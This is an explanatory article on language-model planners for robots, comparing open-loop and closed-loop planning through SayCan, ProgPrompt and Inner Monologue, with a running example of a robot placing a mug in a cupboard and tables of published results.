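# Open-loop and closed-loop planning with language models

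## Planning once and replanning from feedback

A language model can plan for a robot. Given a plain-language instruction, such as "make breakfast", and a list of short actions the robot can already perform, the model returns some of those actions in the order the robot should carry them out. Separate controllers, which engineers trained or programmed beforehand, turn each action into motion. The language model is the planner, and each action on the list is a skill, which the planner calls by name. The planner may also be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Software agents that work through web pages divide the work the same way, with clicks and commands in place of grasps.

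Computer planning is much older than language models. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, searched for sequences of symbolic actions. Planners of this kind need a person to specify the actions and their constraints. A language model has learned from text roughly how people cook, clean and tidy, so it can propose steps for a task that nobody has formalised. But it has no information about the particular kitchen in front of the robot, or about what happens there once the robot starts to move.

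In open-loop planning, the system calls the planner at the start and never changes the plan in response to what happens. In closed-loop planning, it uses observations made along the way to choose the next step or revise the plan. The information that returns to the planner, usually as text or images, is called feedback. The terms come from control engineering. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room's temperature and responds to it.

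### A mug, five skills and a slip

Take the instruction "put the clean mug in the cupboard". A planner might return five skills:

1. find the mug
2. pick it up
3. go to the cupboard
4. open the door
5. place the mug

The order matters because most skills have a precondition, a fact that must be true before the skill can work. Placing the mug requires an open door and a mug in the hand. Opening the door requires a free hand, so this plan suits a robot with two arms. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a one-armed robot fetching a bag of chips from a drawer had to set the bag on the counter to close the drawer, then pick the bag up again.

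Now suppose the mug slips out of the gripper during the lift and settles back on the counter. With a one-shot plan, the robot still moves on to skill three. It drives to the cupboard without the mug, opens the door, lowers its empty gripper to the shelf and performs the release. These later skills may not raise an error, so the robot may well finish its list and stop as though the job were done. The plan was correct when the model wrote it, and after the slip it needed only one more attempt at skill two.

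Besides slips, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, point to two other ways a one-shot plan can fail. The plan may be wrong from the start, or the surroundings may change unpredictably, as when somebody takes the mug while the robot is crossing the room. If the plan is right, the skills are reliable and nobody else touches anything, the one-shot plan succeeds with a single model call.

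### Writing the whole plan without looking

The early work with large models planned this way. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, without training them further. They prompted the models with one example task and its steps, followed by the name of a new task. They tested them on 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household that supports 42 types of action.

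Ten human judges decided whether each plan would complete its task. They accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model and 70% of the plans that people had written for the same tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the people had to write their plans in a restrictive graphical interface. The simulator could run only 8% of the GPT-3 plans. It required permitted actions, objects it recognised, and steps whose preconditions were met. For example, "Microwave the chocolate milk" makes sense to a person, but the simulator had no action called "microwave" and no object called "chocolate milk".

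The repair was to translate each step as the model produced it. A second, smaller language model turned the planner's phrase $\hat a$ and each of the 47,522 permitted steps $a_e$ into vectors, and the system chose the permitted step with the highest score

$$C(f(\hat a), f(a_e)) + \beta \cdot P(\hat a)$$

where $f$ produces the vector, $C$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors, $P$ is the planner's average log probability for its own phrase, and $\beta$ sets how much that probability counts. The chosen step went into the prompt before the planner wrote the next one. The system also picked, as the example in the prompt, whichever known task most resembled the new one. Executability rose from 18% to 79% for Codex and from 8% to 73% for the largest GPT-3. The judges' approval fell, from 65% to 55% and from 78% to 66%. Some phrases packed several actions together ("brush teeth with toothbrush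 and toothpaste") and had no single counterpart, and some plans stopped too early.

The planning remains open-loop even though each translated step returns to the prompt, because that step is only the planner's own output, reworded. Huang and colleagues gave the model no observations of the household and compared it to a person writing a plan from imagination. They also assumed that a low-level controller could carry out steps like "grab cup", so failures such as a slipping mug could not occur in their study.

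### SayCan: choosing one skill at a time

Ahn and colleagues, at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots, put a planner on a real robot in an office kitchen. Their method, SayCan, never lets the language model write freely. The model assigns a probability to each skill description on a fixed list, and the system multiplies this by an estimate of whether the skill would work right now:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

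Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state of the robot and its surroundings, $\ell_\pi$ the text describing skill $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor is the feasibility estimate, or affordance. For picking things up, it came from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output approximates the chance of success given the camera image. The second factor is the language model's score for the skill as a next step. Multiplying the two assumes that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model gives it, and that a skill that fails does not advance it.

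The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, the system adds the skill's name to the text, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest. In the mug example, the language model might give "pick up the mug" a high score at first. If no mug is in view, that skill's feasibility estimate is low, so "find the mug" scores highest overall. Human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans for 101 instructions, compared with 67% when Ahn and colleagues removed the feasibility estimate.

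Then the mug slips. The language model's score depends on the instruction and the names of the earlier skills, and the system adds a name to that record whether or not the skill worked. The text now reads "1. find the mug, 2. pick up the mug". With invented but reasonable numbers, the model gives 0.6 to "go to the cupboard" and 0.02 to picking up the mug again. The feasibility estimate does reflect the current scene, and since the mug is in plain view, it might be 0.9 for another grasp and 0.8 for the drive. The products are 0.48 for leaving and 0.018 for trying again, so the robot leaves. Nothing stops it from trying to place the missing mug at the cupboard either, because Ahn and colleagues fixed the feasibility of placing at 1.0. They reasoned that the language model's scores already reflected that placing comes after picking, but this justifies the fixed value only if the pick worked.

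They acknowledged that the system could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success. Their scores give a rough idea of how much this mattered. In a mock kitchen, raters accepted 84% of plans and saw the robot complete 74% of the tasks; in the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. That 21-point gap consists of tasks where the chosen steps were right but the robot did not get them done, so a better first plan would not have helped. Not all of these failures were dropped objects, and a planner that learned of each failure would not have recovered from every one.

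Wenlong Huang, who had led the zero-shot work, then joined several SayCan researchers on a system to close this gap. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) observed in *Inner Monologue* that both earlier methods in effect assume every proposed step succeeds.

### Three things that can happen to a plan

Closed-loop systems differ in what feedback can change, and *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the cases. Let $g$ be the task and $o_1$ the first observation. The planner writes an initial plan $P_0$ according to $\rho(P_0 \mid g, o_1)$. By step $t$ the system has a history $c_t = (o_1, a'_1, o_2, \ldots, a'_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the primes mark actions the robot took, which may differ from the planned ones. Here $\rho$ stands for writing a whole plan, and $\pi$ stands for choosing one action given a plan, not for a skill as it did in SayCan.

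| | The plan at step $t$ | Where the next action comes from | After the mug slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | $P_t = P_0$ | the next line of $P_0$ | the robot drives to the cupboard |
| Implicit closed-loop | $P_t = P_0$ | $\pi(a'_t \mid g, c_t, P_0)$ | the robot grasps again, then returns to the old list |
| Explicit closed-loop | $\rho(P_t \mid g, c_t, P_{t-1})$ | the first line of the new $P_t$ | the planner writes new remaining steps |

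If the mug lands back on the counter, adjusting one action is enough. If it drops into a sink of dirty water, a second grasp may succeed, but a robot following the old list would then put a dirty mug in the cupboard when the instruction asked for a clean one. The remaining steps need to include washing, assuming the robot has that skill. Sun and colleagues object to keeping $P_0$ because each local choice can be sensible even when the overall plan no longer is. Their own system belongs in the bottom row.

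Wang and colleagues define closed-loop planning differently. They require a planner to generate at least one more plan after its initial one, using updated information about the robot and its environment. A robot that retries the grasp and goes back to $P_0$ does not meet this requirement, so the middle row of the table is open-loop under their definition.

The two schemes can be hard to apply to real systems. Sun and colleagues put Inner Monologue in the middle row, among methods with a fixed plan, but it generates its steps one at a time as feedback arrives, so it never has a complete $P_0$. Wang and colleagues list SayCan among the methods that replan after every action, which is right if one counts calls to the model. Inner Monologue also correctly describes SayCan as a system whose language model gets no closed-loop feedback. SayCan keeps its feasibility estimates up to date but never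 tells the language model that a grasp failed, and for recovering a dropped mug, that feedback matters more than the number of calls.

It seems best to distinguish closed-loop planning from replanning. In closed-loop planning, observations made during the task affect the next step or the rest of the plan, as in both lower rows of the table. Replanning is narrower because it requires the system to call the planner again during the task and get a new or amended plan.

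### The other loop, inside the skill

Another source of confusion is that a skill usually contains a feedback loop of its own. SayCan's picking controller repeatedly took in camera images and output small movements of the arm and gripper until it issued a signal to stop. If the mug shifts while the fingers are closing, such a controller can correct for it without the planner. The planner is needed when the controller has stopped and the mug is not in the hand.

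*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as one loop inside another. In the outer loop, a vision-language model uses the observations so far to write a short instruction, such as "pick up the mug". In the inner loop, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a short instruction directly into motor commands, repeatedly acts on new observations while the instruction stays the same. The inner loop ends when a termination condition is met, and then the outer loop runs again. The condition might be based on a timer or a success detector (a model or rule that checks whether the skill worked). The outer loop runs less often because each call to its larger model takes a lot of computation.

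The gap between the two speeds varies widely. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), tabulates how often the upper layer of various systems updates. SayCan chooses its next skill after finishing each one. Hi Robot, a later system that passes short language commands to its controller, updates them every second or whenever a person speaks to it. In GR00T N1, the upper model runs ten times a second and motor commands go out 120 times a second. The upper model passes on numerical features instead of a named skill, so it is a planner only in a loose sense.

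Newer general models can take on more low-level control, and the survey reports a test of how much they should handle. In 20 simulated tasks with three runs each, GPT-6 Astra used camera views to propose a target position for the gripper. When an ordinary controller filled in the movement towards the target, 58.3% of runs succeeded, compared with 40.0% when the model had to generate all eight frames of the movement itself. The test is small, but it favours leaving the fast control loop to a system built for it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes that when a model writes the control code and nothing else responds to feedback between its calls, a slipping grasp can't be corrected until the next round of reasoning.

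In papers, "open-loop" may mean that the plan is not revised, that the movements do not respond to sensors, or occasionally both. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes a short control program for a simulated arm. After the program has run for 50 steps, the model looks at the scene again and rewrites the program, which takes a median of 18.8 seconds. One caption describes the program as running "open-loop" for those steps, while the method section calls it closed-loop within the block because it receives fresh observations at every step. Both descriptions are accurate, since the code stays fixed while the movements respond to the sensors. The paper's "open-loop" baseline is a program that the model writes once for the whole 500-step episode, and it also reacts at every step. It could follow a mug that someone nudged along the counter, but if its code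 closed the gripper a centimetre too high, it would keep doing so until the episode ended.

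## Writing a plan that checks itself: ProgPrompt

A language model that writes its whole plan before the robot moves can still prepare for problems by including recovery steps in the plan. In *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Southern California and NVIDIA, the model writes the plan as a short program. The program includes assertions between actions, which check a fact about the world and trigger a recovery step if it does not hold.

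### The prompt is an unfinished program

GPT-3's training text included a great deal of Python code, so the prompt takes the form of a Python file that breaks off partway. For the mug task it might look like this:

```python
from actions import find <obj>, grab <obj>, open <obj>, putin <obj> <obj>, ...

objects = ['mug', 'cupboard', 'plate', 'sink', 'lime', 'garbagecan', ...]

def throw_away_lime():
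    ...    # a complete example plan

def put_clean_mug_in_cupboard():
```

The model then writes the missing function body, perhaps as follows:

```python
    # 1: pick up the mug
    find('mug')
    assert('close' to 'mug')
        else: find('mug')
    grab('mug')
    # 2: open the cupboard
    find('cupboard')
    assert('cupboard' is 'opened')
        else: open('cupboard')
    # 3: put the mug inside
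    assert('mug' in 'hands')
        else: find('mug')
        else: grab('mug')
    assert('close' to 'cupboard')
        else: find('cupboard')
    putin('mug', 'cupboard')
    # 4: Done
```

The import line lists the robot's skills. ProgPrompt gives the model the permitted steps and the objects in the scene before it writes a plan, whereas the earlier zero-shot system translated the model's phrases into permitted steps afterwards. An engineer can adapt the planner to another robot by replacing the import line, or to another house by replacing the object list. The model can still invent an action or object, but it is less likely to.

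Each example task is a function named after the task, with a working plan as its body. Singh and colleagues used three: putting a wine glass in a cabinet, throwing away a lime and washing a mug. They tested one to seven examples, and GPT-3 did about equally well with two or more.

The comments divide the task into sub-goals. They resemble chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Stating the next goal in words makes the model less likely to stray from the task or repeat itself.

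When one of these Python-like assertions fails, the interpreter runs the `else` lines beneath it in order, then continues with the plan. In real Python, a failed `assert` would stop the program.

Suppose the mug slips back onto the counter during `grab`. The robot still goes to the cupboard and opens it, because the program doesn't check for the mug until after that. That check fails, so the robot goes back and picks up the mug. Because it is now at the counter, the check on its position also fails, and it returns to the cupboard before placing the mug. The order of the two checks matters. If the program checked the robot's position first, that check would pass, and the robot would go back for the mug and then try to put it in the cupboard from across the kitchen.

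### How an assertion gets its answer

VirtualHome, the simulated household, keeps a state graph that records every object, its condition and its relations to other objects. When the program reaches an assertion, the system extracts the entries about the relevant object and turns them into text. In an example on Singh, Blukis and colleagues' poster for *ProgPrompt*, the model receives text stating that the microwave is open, switched off and on the kitchen counter, and that the robot has the salmon. The assertion that the microwave is open comes next, and the model answers "True". The prompt for this call also includes solved examples. In one, the assertion places cereal on the bookshelf, but the state text places it on a wall shelf, so the answer is "False".

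A simple rule could look up the same facts. *PROGPROMPT* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2023), a later journal version, gives generality as the reason for using a language model instead of hand-written rules. It also suggests that a model working from images could do the job where no state graph exists, as on a real robot.

GPT-3 runs once to write the plan and again at each assertion, but the later calls return only true or false and cannot change the program. The facts about the scene come directly from the simulator, so there are no perception errors, such as mistaking a closed door for an open one.

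### Fifty attempts in a simulated home

Singh and colleagues collected 70 household tasks and tested the planner on ten of them. They ran each task five times because the model samples its output, so its plans vary. An attempt succeeded only if every condition relevant to the task held at the end. With GPT-3 as the planner, they also tested removing the comments, the assertions, or both from the example programs. The success counts in the table are the success rates multiplied by the 50 attempts.

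| Comments | Assertions | Success rate | Successes in 50 | Actions that could run | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.34 | 17 | 84% | 65% |
| yes | no | 0.28 | 14 | 82% | 56% |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 15 | 65% | 58% |
| no | no | 0.18 | 9 | 68% | 42% |

The assertions added three successes when the prompt had comments and six when it did not. The gain of three in fifty could be luck, since the success rate with both comments and assertions varied by about eight points between runs. Still, the assertions raised both the number of successes and the share of goal conditions met in each comparison.

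Prompts in ordinary English produced no successes, either with the earlier zero-shot method or with a version of ProgPrompt that described the objects and examples in words. The comparison with the worded version is imperfect, though, because a small GPT-2 model had to translate its English steps into actions and may have mistranslated some sound plans.

VirtualHome is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The assertions here therefore caught mistakes in the plan itself, such as trying to open the fridge without first going to it, rather than chance failures such as dropping a mug. Singh and colleagues say the checks help when the model has put actions in the wrong order or left one out.

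Assertions could help more on a robot whose skills fail at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan uses five skills and each works 90% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. If a reliable check follows each skill and allows one retry, and a failure leaves the world in a state where the retry can work, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan 95%. This gain could not appear in VirtualHome, where skills do not fail at random.

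The results for single tasks also suggest caution. Ten of the 17 successes came from throwing away an apple and putting salmon in the fridge, two tasks that closely resemble the lime and wine-glass examples in the prompt. The planner never succeeded at the two longest tasks, microwaving salmon (11 actions) and washing a plate (18 actions), but it made only ten attempts at them in total. Length also cannot be the whole explanation, because the planner failed every time at two shorter tasks, making toast (8 actions) and eating chips on the sofa (5 actions).

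For toast, every action ran, but the attempts still failed. The scoring may explain some of these failures, because it compared the final state with a single recorded ending. A robot that left the salmon on the counter instead of the table could fail. In two other simulated homes, with ten tasks each, the success rate was 0.56. The choice of home and tasks therefore affected the success rate more than the assertions did.

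### No assertions on the real arm

Singh and colleagues also ran ProgPrompt on a physical robot arm with one skill, picking up an object and putting it in or on another. An object detector supplied the object list. The arm completed seven of nine runs on tasks such as sorting fruit onto a plate and bottles into a box.

These runs don't show whether feedback helps, because the programs contained no assertions. The team could not track the state of the table reliably enough to check them. One of the two failed runs was a gripper failure, which an assertion might have caught. In the other, the model mistook a soup can for a bottle, and a check on the grasp would have missed the error. GPT-4 later produced the correct plan for that task.

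### What later models have scored

The benchmark remained hard for newer models. In the journal version, Singh and colleagues reran the ten tasks with text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, which scored 0.47. GPT-4 scored only 0.37.

*CodeAgents* (Yang, He et al., 2025) followed the same test protocol with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its programs kept the assertions, and the system also called the planner again after serious failures. It scored 0.56 and used about 41% fewer tokens than a version with plans in ordinary English, which scored 0.36. This supports writing plans as programs, but it doesn't isolate the value of replanning, because the 0.40 the paper lists for ProgPrompt is the 2022 result with Codex, an older model.

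Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the largest rerun, in *TESS*. They built a new set of VirtualHome tasks, tested on 1,000 of them, and used GPT-4.1 for every prompted method. The table shows some of the success rates. Tasks with new objects tended to be harder because they involved more objects.

| Method | Information the planner receives | Familiar tasks | New objects | New task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
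| ProgPrompt | list of objects | 49.9% | 24.2% | 50.9% |
| ReAct, which chooses one action at a time | what the agent can see at each step | 55.2% | 21.7% | 53.7% |
| Zero-shot planner with written reasoning | complete state graph | 75.5% | 46.0% | 73.4% |
| TESS | what the agent finds by exploring | 85.1% | 71.4% | 74.7% |

ReAct gets a new observation after every action but performs about the same as ProgPrompt. The zero-shot planner from the previous section does far better than either, with no feedback but the complete state graph at the start. In a household that only the agent changes, a good description of the scene at the start seems to help more than checks along the way.

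TESS, a system proposed by Xu and colleagues, also checks a plan before carrying it out. A model writes two Python functions for each type of action, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. The agent explores until it has seen the objects it needs, and then a search program tries out sequences of actions in a simulation built from these functions. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that the approach assumes actions succeed and the surroundings don't otherwise change.

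Other versions of the benchmark give lower scores:

- In *STEP Planner* (2025), ProgPrompt completed 3% of the tasks in a set with long action sequences and many objects.
- *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested two models on 338 problems that required a sequence of actions. They solved 14% and 32% with a single answer each, and 33% and 36% when the system sampled several answers, validated them and took a vote.
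- In *CausGround* (2026), the planner had to work from images. Three open models averaged 24.9%, and 53.3% when the system also supplied explicit preconditions and effects for each action.

Models now succeed on some long tasks. On the 25 tasks in *CausGround* that need 11 to 22 actions, this extra information raised the success rate of the strongest of the three models from 12% to 44%. Those models had 9 to 35 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when Xu and colleagues published. These figures therefore don't measure what the strongest planners of late 2026 could do in VirtualHome.

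### Recovery for foreseen failures only

ProgPrompt's model writes every recovery step before the robot moves, so the program covers only the failures that the model predicted. For example, if the mug is inside a closed dishwasher, the robot can stand next to it, so the distance check passes, but the grasp fails. A later check finds that the mug isn't in the robot's hand, and the recovery step sends the robot back to attempt the same impossible grasp. Singh and colleagues saw this kind of failure when the agent found an object in a cabinet but had no step for opening the cabinet.

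The agent also finds out that an action failed only if a later assertion happens to test something the action should have changed. If the mug slips again on the second attempt, the program above does not check again, and the robot tries to place a mug it isn't holding.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a plan that fails because it lacks a check. The task is to eat bread on the sofa. The plan has the agent find the sofa, go to the bread, check that the bread is near, pick it up and then sit down. Sitting fails because the agent has moved away from the sofa, and the plan has no assertion before that step to catch the problem. When the error message is sent back to the model, it adds the missing check. Sun and colleagues build this repair into the assertions, so that a failed one triggers a rewrite of the plan.

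An assertion can also pass when the task has gone wrong. If the mug falls into dirty water and the robot picks it out, the assertion that the mug is in its hand still passes and the program continues. ProgPrompt does not distinguish between two objects of the same type. If a clean mug and a dirty one are on the counter, `'mug' in 'hands'` is true whichever one the robot picks up. Numbered names such as `mug_1` and `mug_2` would help.

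### Is it open-loop or closed-loop?

Researchers have classified ProgPrompt in different ways. Sun and colleagues call it a closed-loop method with a fixed plan. Naouali and colleagues, who developed VLCP, group it with methods that query the model once, before execution, and never observe the scene again. Singh and colleagues, who developed ProgPrompt, describe its plan generation as "open-loop", with precondition checks during execution.

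Most of the disagreement over whether ProgPrompt is open-loop or closed-loop disappears if planning and execution are considered separately. The model writes the program once and never revises it. Wang and colleagues require at least one further plan for closed-loop planning, so ProgPrompt is open-loop by their definition. But in VirtualHome, the robot's next action depends on what the system observes at each assertion, so execution is closed-loop.

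Sun and colleagues' label therefore fits the simulated experiments better, though a little loosely. In their definition, the model chooses a changed action after it receives feedback, but in ProgPrompt the model chose the alternative beforehand, and feedback only determines whether the robot uses it. Older planning research calls a plan with branches like these a contingent plan.

The description from Naouali and colleagues is accurate for the physical arm, where ProgPrompt ran without assertions, but not for VirtualHome, where GPT-3 received a fresh description of the relevant objects at every assertion check. Their open-loop baseline, which they equate with ProgPrompt's protocol, therefore does not test ProgPrompt with its assertions.

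Both groups place Code as Policies alongside ProgPrompt. Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google developed Code as Policies at about the same time, and it also has a model complete a program from examples. Its skills take numbers such as the arm's position and speed, whereas ProgPrompt's take object names. Its programs can also call perception functions, for example to get an object's position. Such a program is closed-loop only if it calls those functions again after the robot starts to move.

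### Which checks to write into a first plan

The most useful place for a check is right after a skill that often fails, before the robot moves away. The mug program tests the robot's hand only at the cupboard, so if the grab fails, the robot has to make an extra trip. A check right after `grab` would add almost no work. A second check before placing the mug is still useful, because the robot may drop it on the way.

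A plan should check each precondition just before the skill that depends on it, especially if an earlier step could have undone it, as in the sofa example. It should check the robot's position last, because recovering from any other failed check may move the robot.

Asking the model for as many checks as it can think of can harm a plan, because the model may invent preconditions. One of the methods compared in *CausGround* had the model criticise and revise its own plan. The model sometimes wrongly decided that an object was inside a cabinet and ruined a valid plan by adding steps to open it. Preconditions should come from the documentation of each skill or from trials. *CausGround* obtains them by comparing the state of the world before successful and failed attempts at the same action.

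A check also needs a sensor that can reliably detect the condition being checked. If a camera often fails to see a mug in the gripper, the recovery step will send the robot looking for a mug it already holds. In that case it is better to leave out the check or use another signal, such as how far the gripper's fingers have closed.

Finally, the plan should test the goal itself and have somewhere to go when recovery fails. In the 2022 experiment, 97% of the actions for washing a plate ran, and no attempt succeeded. The end of the mug program could read:

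```python
    grab('mug')
    assert('mug' in 'hands')
        else: find('mug')
        else: grab('mug')
    ...
    assert('mug' in 'hands')
        else: stop('no mug in hand')
    assert('close' to 'cupboard')
        else: find('cupboard')
    putin('mug', 'cupboard')
    assert('mug' inside 'cupboard')
        else: stop('mug not in cupboard')
```

Here `stop` is an addition to ProgPrompt's skills. It ends the program and passes its message to a person or back to the planner, so the robot does not report that it is done after an unforeseen failure.

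## Telling the planner what happened after each step: Inner Monologue

ProgPrompt's planner can write a recovery step only for a failure it has predicted. Inner Monologue, by Huang and colleagues, removes the need to predict failures. After each skill, the system describes the outcome to the language model in words, and the model then chooses the next skill. The paper appeared in July 2022, and the team presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that December.

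### A transcript that grows

The language model receives only text, with no camera images or signals from the robot's joints. The text begins with a few worked examples and the person's instruction. The model continues it by naming a skill, which a separate controller attempts. The system then adds a description of the outcome to the end of the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model writes "done" or the system reaches a limit on the number of steps.

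For the mug task, the text might grow as follows. The wording is invented.

| Line | Text | Who or what adds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: put the clean mug in the cupboard | a person |
| 2 | Objects in view: mug, plate, sink, cupboard | object detector |
| 3 | Next skill: pick up the mug | language model |
| 4 | Outcome: failed | success detector |
| 5 | Objects in view: mug, plate, sink, cupboard | object detector |
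| 6 | Next skill: pick up the mug | language model |
| 7 | Outcome: succeeded | success detector |
| 8 | Next skill: go to the cupboard | language model |

The text continues in the same way until the mug is on the shelf. The language model writes line 6 because a second try is a likely continuation of text in which the first has just failed, not because the system has a rule for retrying failed grasps.

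If $g$ is the task, $a_k$ the skill named at step $k$ and $f_k$ the feedback that followed it, the model chooses the next skill from

$$\pi(a_t \mid g, a_1, f_1, a_2, f_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$$

SayCan's language model uses the same expression without the $f$ terms, and Ahn and colleagues pointed to Inner Monologue as the extension that adds them.

The kitchen version of Inner Monologue kept SayCan's scoring. In the invented SayCan example, the robot left without the mug because the language model scored another grasp at only 0.02. Suppose the line "Outcome: failed" raises that score to 0.5 and lowers the score for leaving to 0.1. Multiplying by the same feasibility estimates as before gives 0.45 for the grasp and 0.08 for leaving, so the robot tries again.

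### Success, scene and questions

Huang and colleagues studied three kinds of feedback. Success detection gives a yes or no on whether the last skill worked. Passive scene description gives information in a fixed form at every step, such as a list of recognised objects. Active scene description gives answers to free-form questions that the planner writes. Either a person or a model that answers questions about images can provide these answers.

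One kind of feedback may not be enough. If the mug slips back onto the counter, the planner only needs to be told that the grasp failed. But if the mug falls into a sink of dirty water, that message would only lead it to try the grasp again. A scene description that includes the mug's position would show that it is in the sink, but the planner might still have to ask whether the mug is clean, because an object detector built to name things would not normally report dirt.

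Active description adds no work when the planner has no question, but it depends on the planner asking the right one. Knowing when a question is worth a person's time is a separate problem. Huang and colleagues demonstrated active description, but their three experiments measured only success detection and passive description.

### Blocks and bowls in simulation

In the first experiment, a simulated arm rearranged blocks and bowls on a table. The language model chose the pick-and-place moves, and a trained controller carried out each one. Huang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, adding random noise so that moves would sometimes go wrong.

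Inner Monologue compared three versions of the planner. The first received only a list of objects. The second also received a success report after each move. The third received the object list and a description of which parts of the goal the robot had achieved so far.

Inner Monologue uses CLIPort as a baseline. CLIPort is a network that maps an instruction and an image directly to a pick-and-place move, and it was trained on the full instructions for some of the tasks. It cannot tell when a task is finished, so in one version the simulator supplied a stop signal as soon as the goal was met. The table gives five of the tasks.

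| Task | CLIPort with stop signal | Object list only | Objects and success | Objects and progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block to a named place | 74% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 32% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Put all the blocks in one named bowl | 94% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Put each block in the bowl of its colour | 0% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Put the blocks in different corners | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |

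Feedback helped most clearly in matching blocks to bowls, where successes rose from 28 to 41 out of 50, a difference unlikely to be luck. Each block in this task has its own destination, so after a bad move the planner needs to know which blocks are already in the right bowl. When the task was to put every block in the same bowl, feedback made no clear difference, and the three versions scored within five successes of one another.

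With the stop signal, CLIPort beat every version of the planner at stacking and at the single bowl, but the signal gave it information that the planner had to work out. When CLIPort ran for a fixed number of steps instead, its success rate was 32% on the single bowl and 2% on stacking. It had trained on both of those tasks, and it never succeeded on the last two in the table, which were new to it. The language-model planner's main advantage was that it needed no training on any full task.

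Only the best version had the model write out its reasoning before each move, including which parts of the goal remained. Huang and colleagues added this because they found that it kept the model's statements about the goal consistent. The rise from 56% to 82% therefore reflects both progress feedback and written reasoning. The rise from 56% to 70%, or seven more successes out of 50, comes from the success report alone.

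### Fruit, bottles and a real arm

The second experiment used a physical arm on two tasks: finishing a stack of three blocks, and sorting fruit and bottles onto different plates. Each version ran ten times per task, and Huang and colleagues again disturbed the arm's movements.

The open-loop version succeeded in 4 of 20 runs (20%). Updating the list of objects during the task raised the success rate to 45%, and success reports alone raised it to 40%. With both, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 runs (90%).

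Each kind of feedback alone added four or five successes, and the two together added fourteen. A plausible reason is that each provides information the other lacks. A success report shows that a grasp failed, but not what else is on the table. The object list can miss hidden objects, since a block at the bottom of a stack may disappear from the camera's view without having moved. The system therefore listed the objects it could see separately from those it had seen earlier but no longer could. It still could not always tell from that list whether the last move had worked.

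This experiment has the cleanest feedback of the three, because an object detector and simple rules applied to its output supplied all of it, with no help from a simulator or a person. It is also the narrowest experiment, with only two tasks.

### The kitchen, with people interfering

The third experiment used the same robot and office kitchen as SayCan. SayCan was the natural baseline because its plans were often correct even when the robot failed to carry them out. The gap was widest with drawers. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because small failures accumulated across the chain of movements.

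Huang and colleagues compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue in 120 evaluations, some under normal conditions and some in which people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. One version added success reports from a trained image classifier, and the other added both those reports and a list of the objects present.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object list |
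|---|---|---|---|
| **Undisturbed** | | | |
| Manipulation | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Manipulation and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| **Disturbed** | | | |
| Manipulation | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All runs** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

When nobody interfered, success reports made almost no difference. They helped in one of three groups of tasks, where the success rate rose from 50% to 62.5%, which would be one extra success if each version had eight runs. When people interfered, SayCan nearly always failed without the reports, but succeeded in a quarter to nearly half of the runs with them. Most of the overall gain from 30.8% to 48.7% therefore comes from recovering from failures that people caused on purpose.

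The result is still informative, because deliberate disturbance is a sensible way to test recovery and the version with success reports used the same kind of planner and skills as SayCan. But the overall figures depend on how often the experimenters interfered. In a kitchen where skills seldom fail, the benefit of success reports would be closer to the benefit in the undisturbed rows. The totals also can't be compared directly with the 74% and 60% that SayCan scored in its own study, which used other instructions and no such interference. For example, SayCan completed 33% of drawer requests in one study and 83.3% in the other.

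The 120 runs were spread over three systems and six conditions, so each percentage is based on fewer than seven runs on average, and the individual rows are weak evidence. The drawer and driving results under disturbance are the most persuasive, because SayCan never succeeded there, the differences are large, and the explanation is obvious.

### How much of this was the feedback?

Some of the feedback was better than a working robot would get. In the simulation, scripts with access to the simulator's true state wrote the reports, and in the kitchen, a person supplied the list of objects. The rise from 48.7% to 60.4% was therefore measured with an accurate list, and a robot that had to recognise the objects itself would probably gain less. Only the success reports in the kitchen came from a learned detector, and even a detector that is right most of the time can mislead the planner often over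 a long task.

Such mistakes stay in the transcript. If the detector reports success after the mug slips, the model plans from that false report at every later step unless another line contradicts it.

The planner also sometimes ignored correct feedback. Huang and colleagues saw it propose skills for objects that were not in the scene, even though the text described what was there. Feedback only changes which continuations are likely, so the model may not act on it. In the kitchen, SayCan's feasibility estimate gives some protection by assigning a low score to picking up an absent object, but the tabletop versions had no such estimate.

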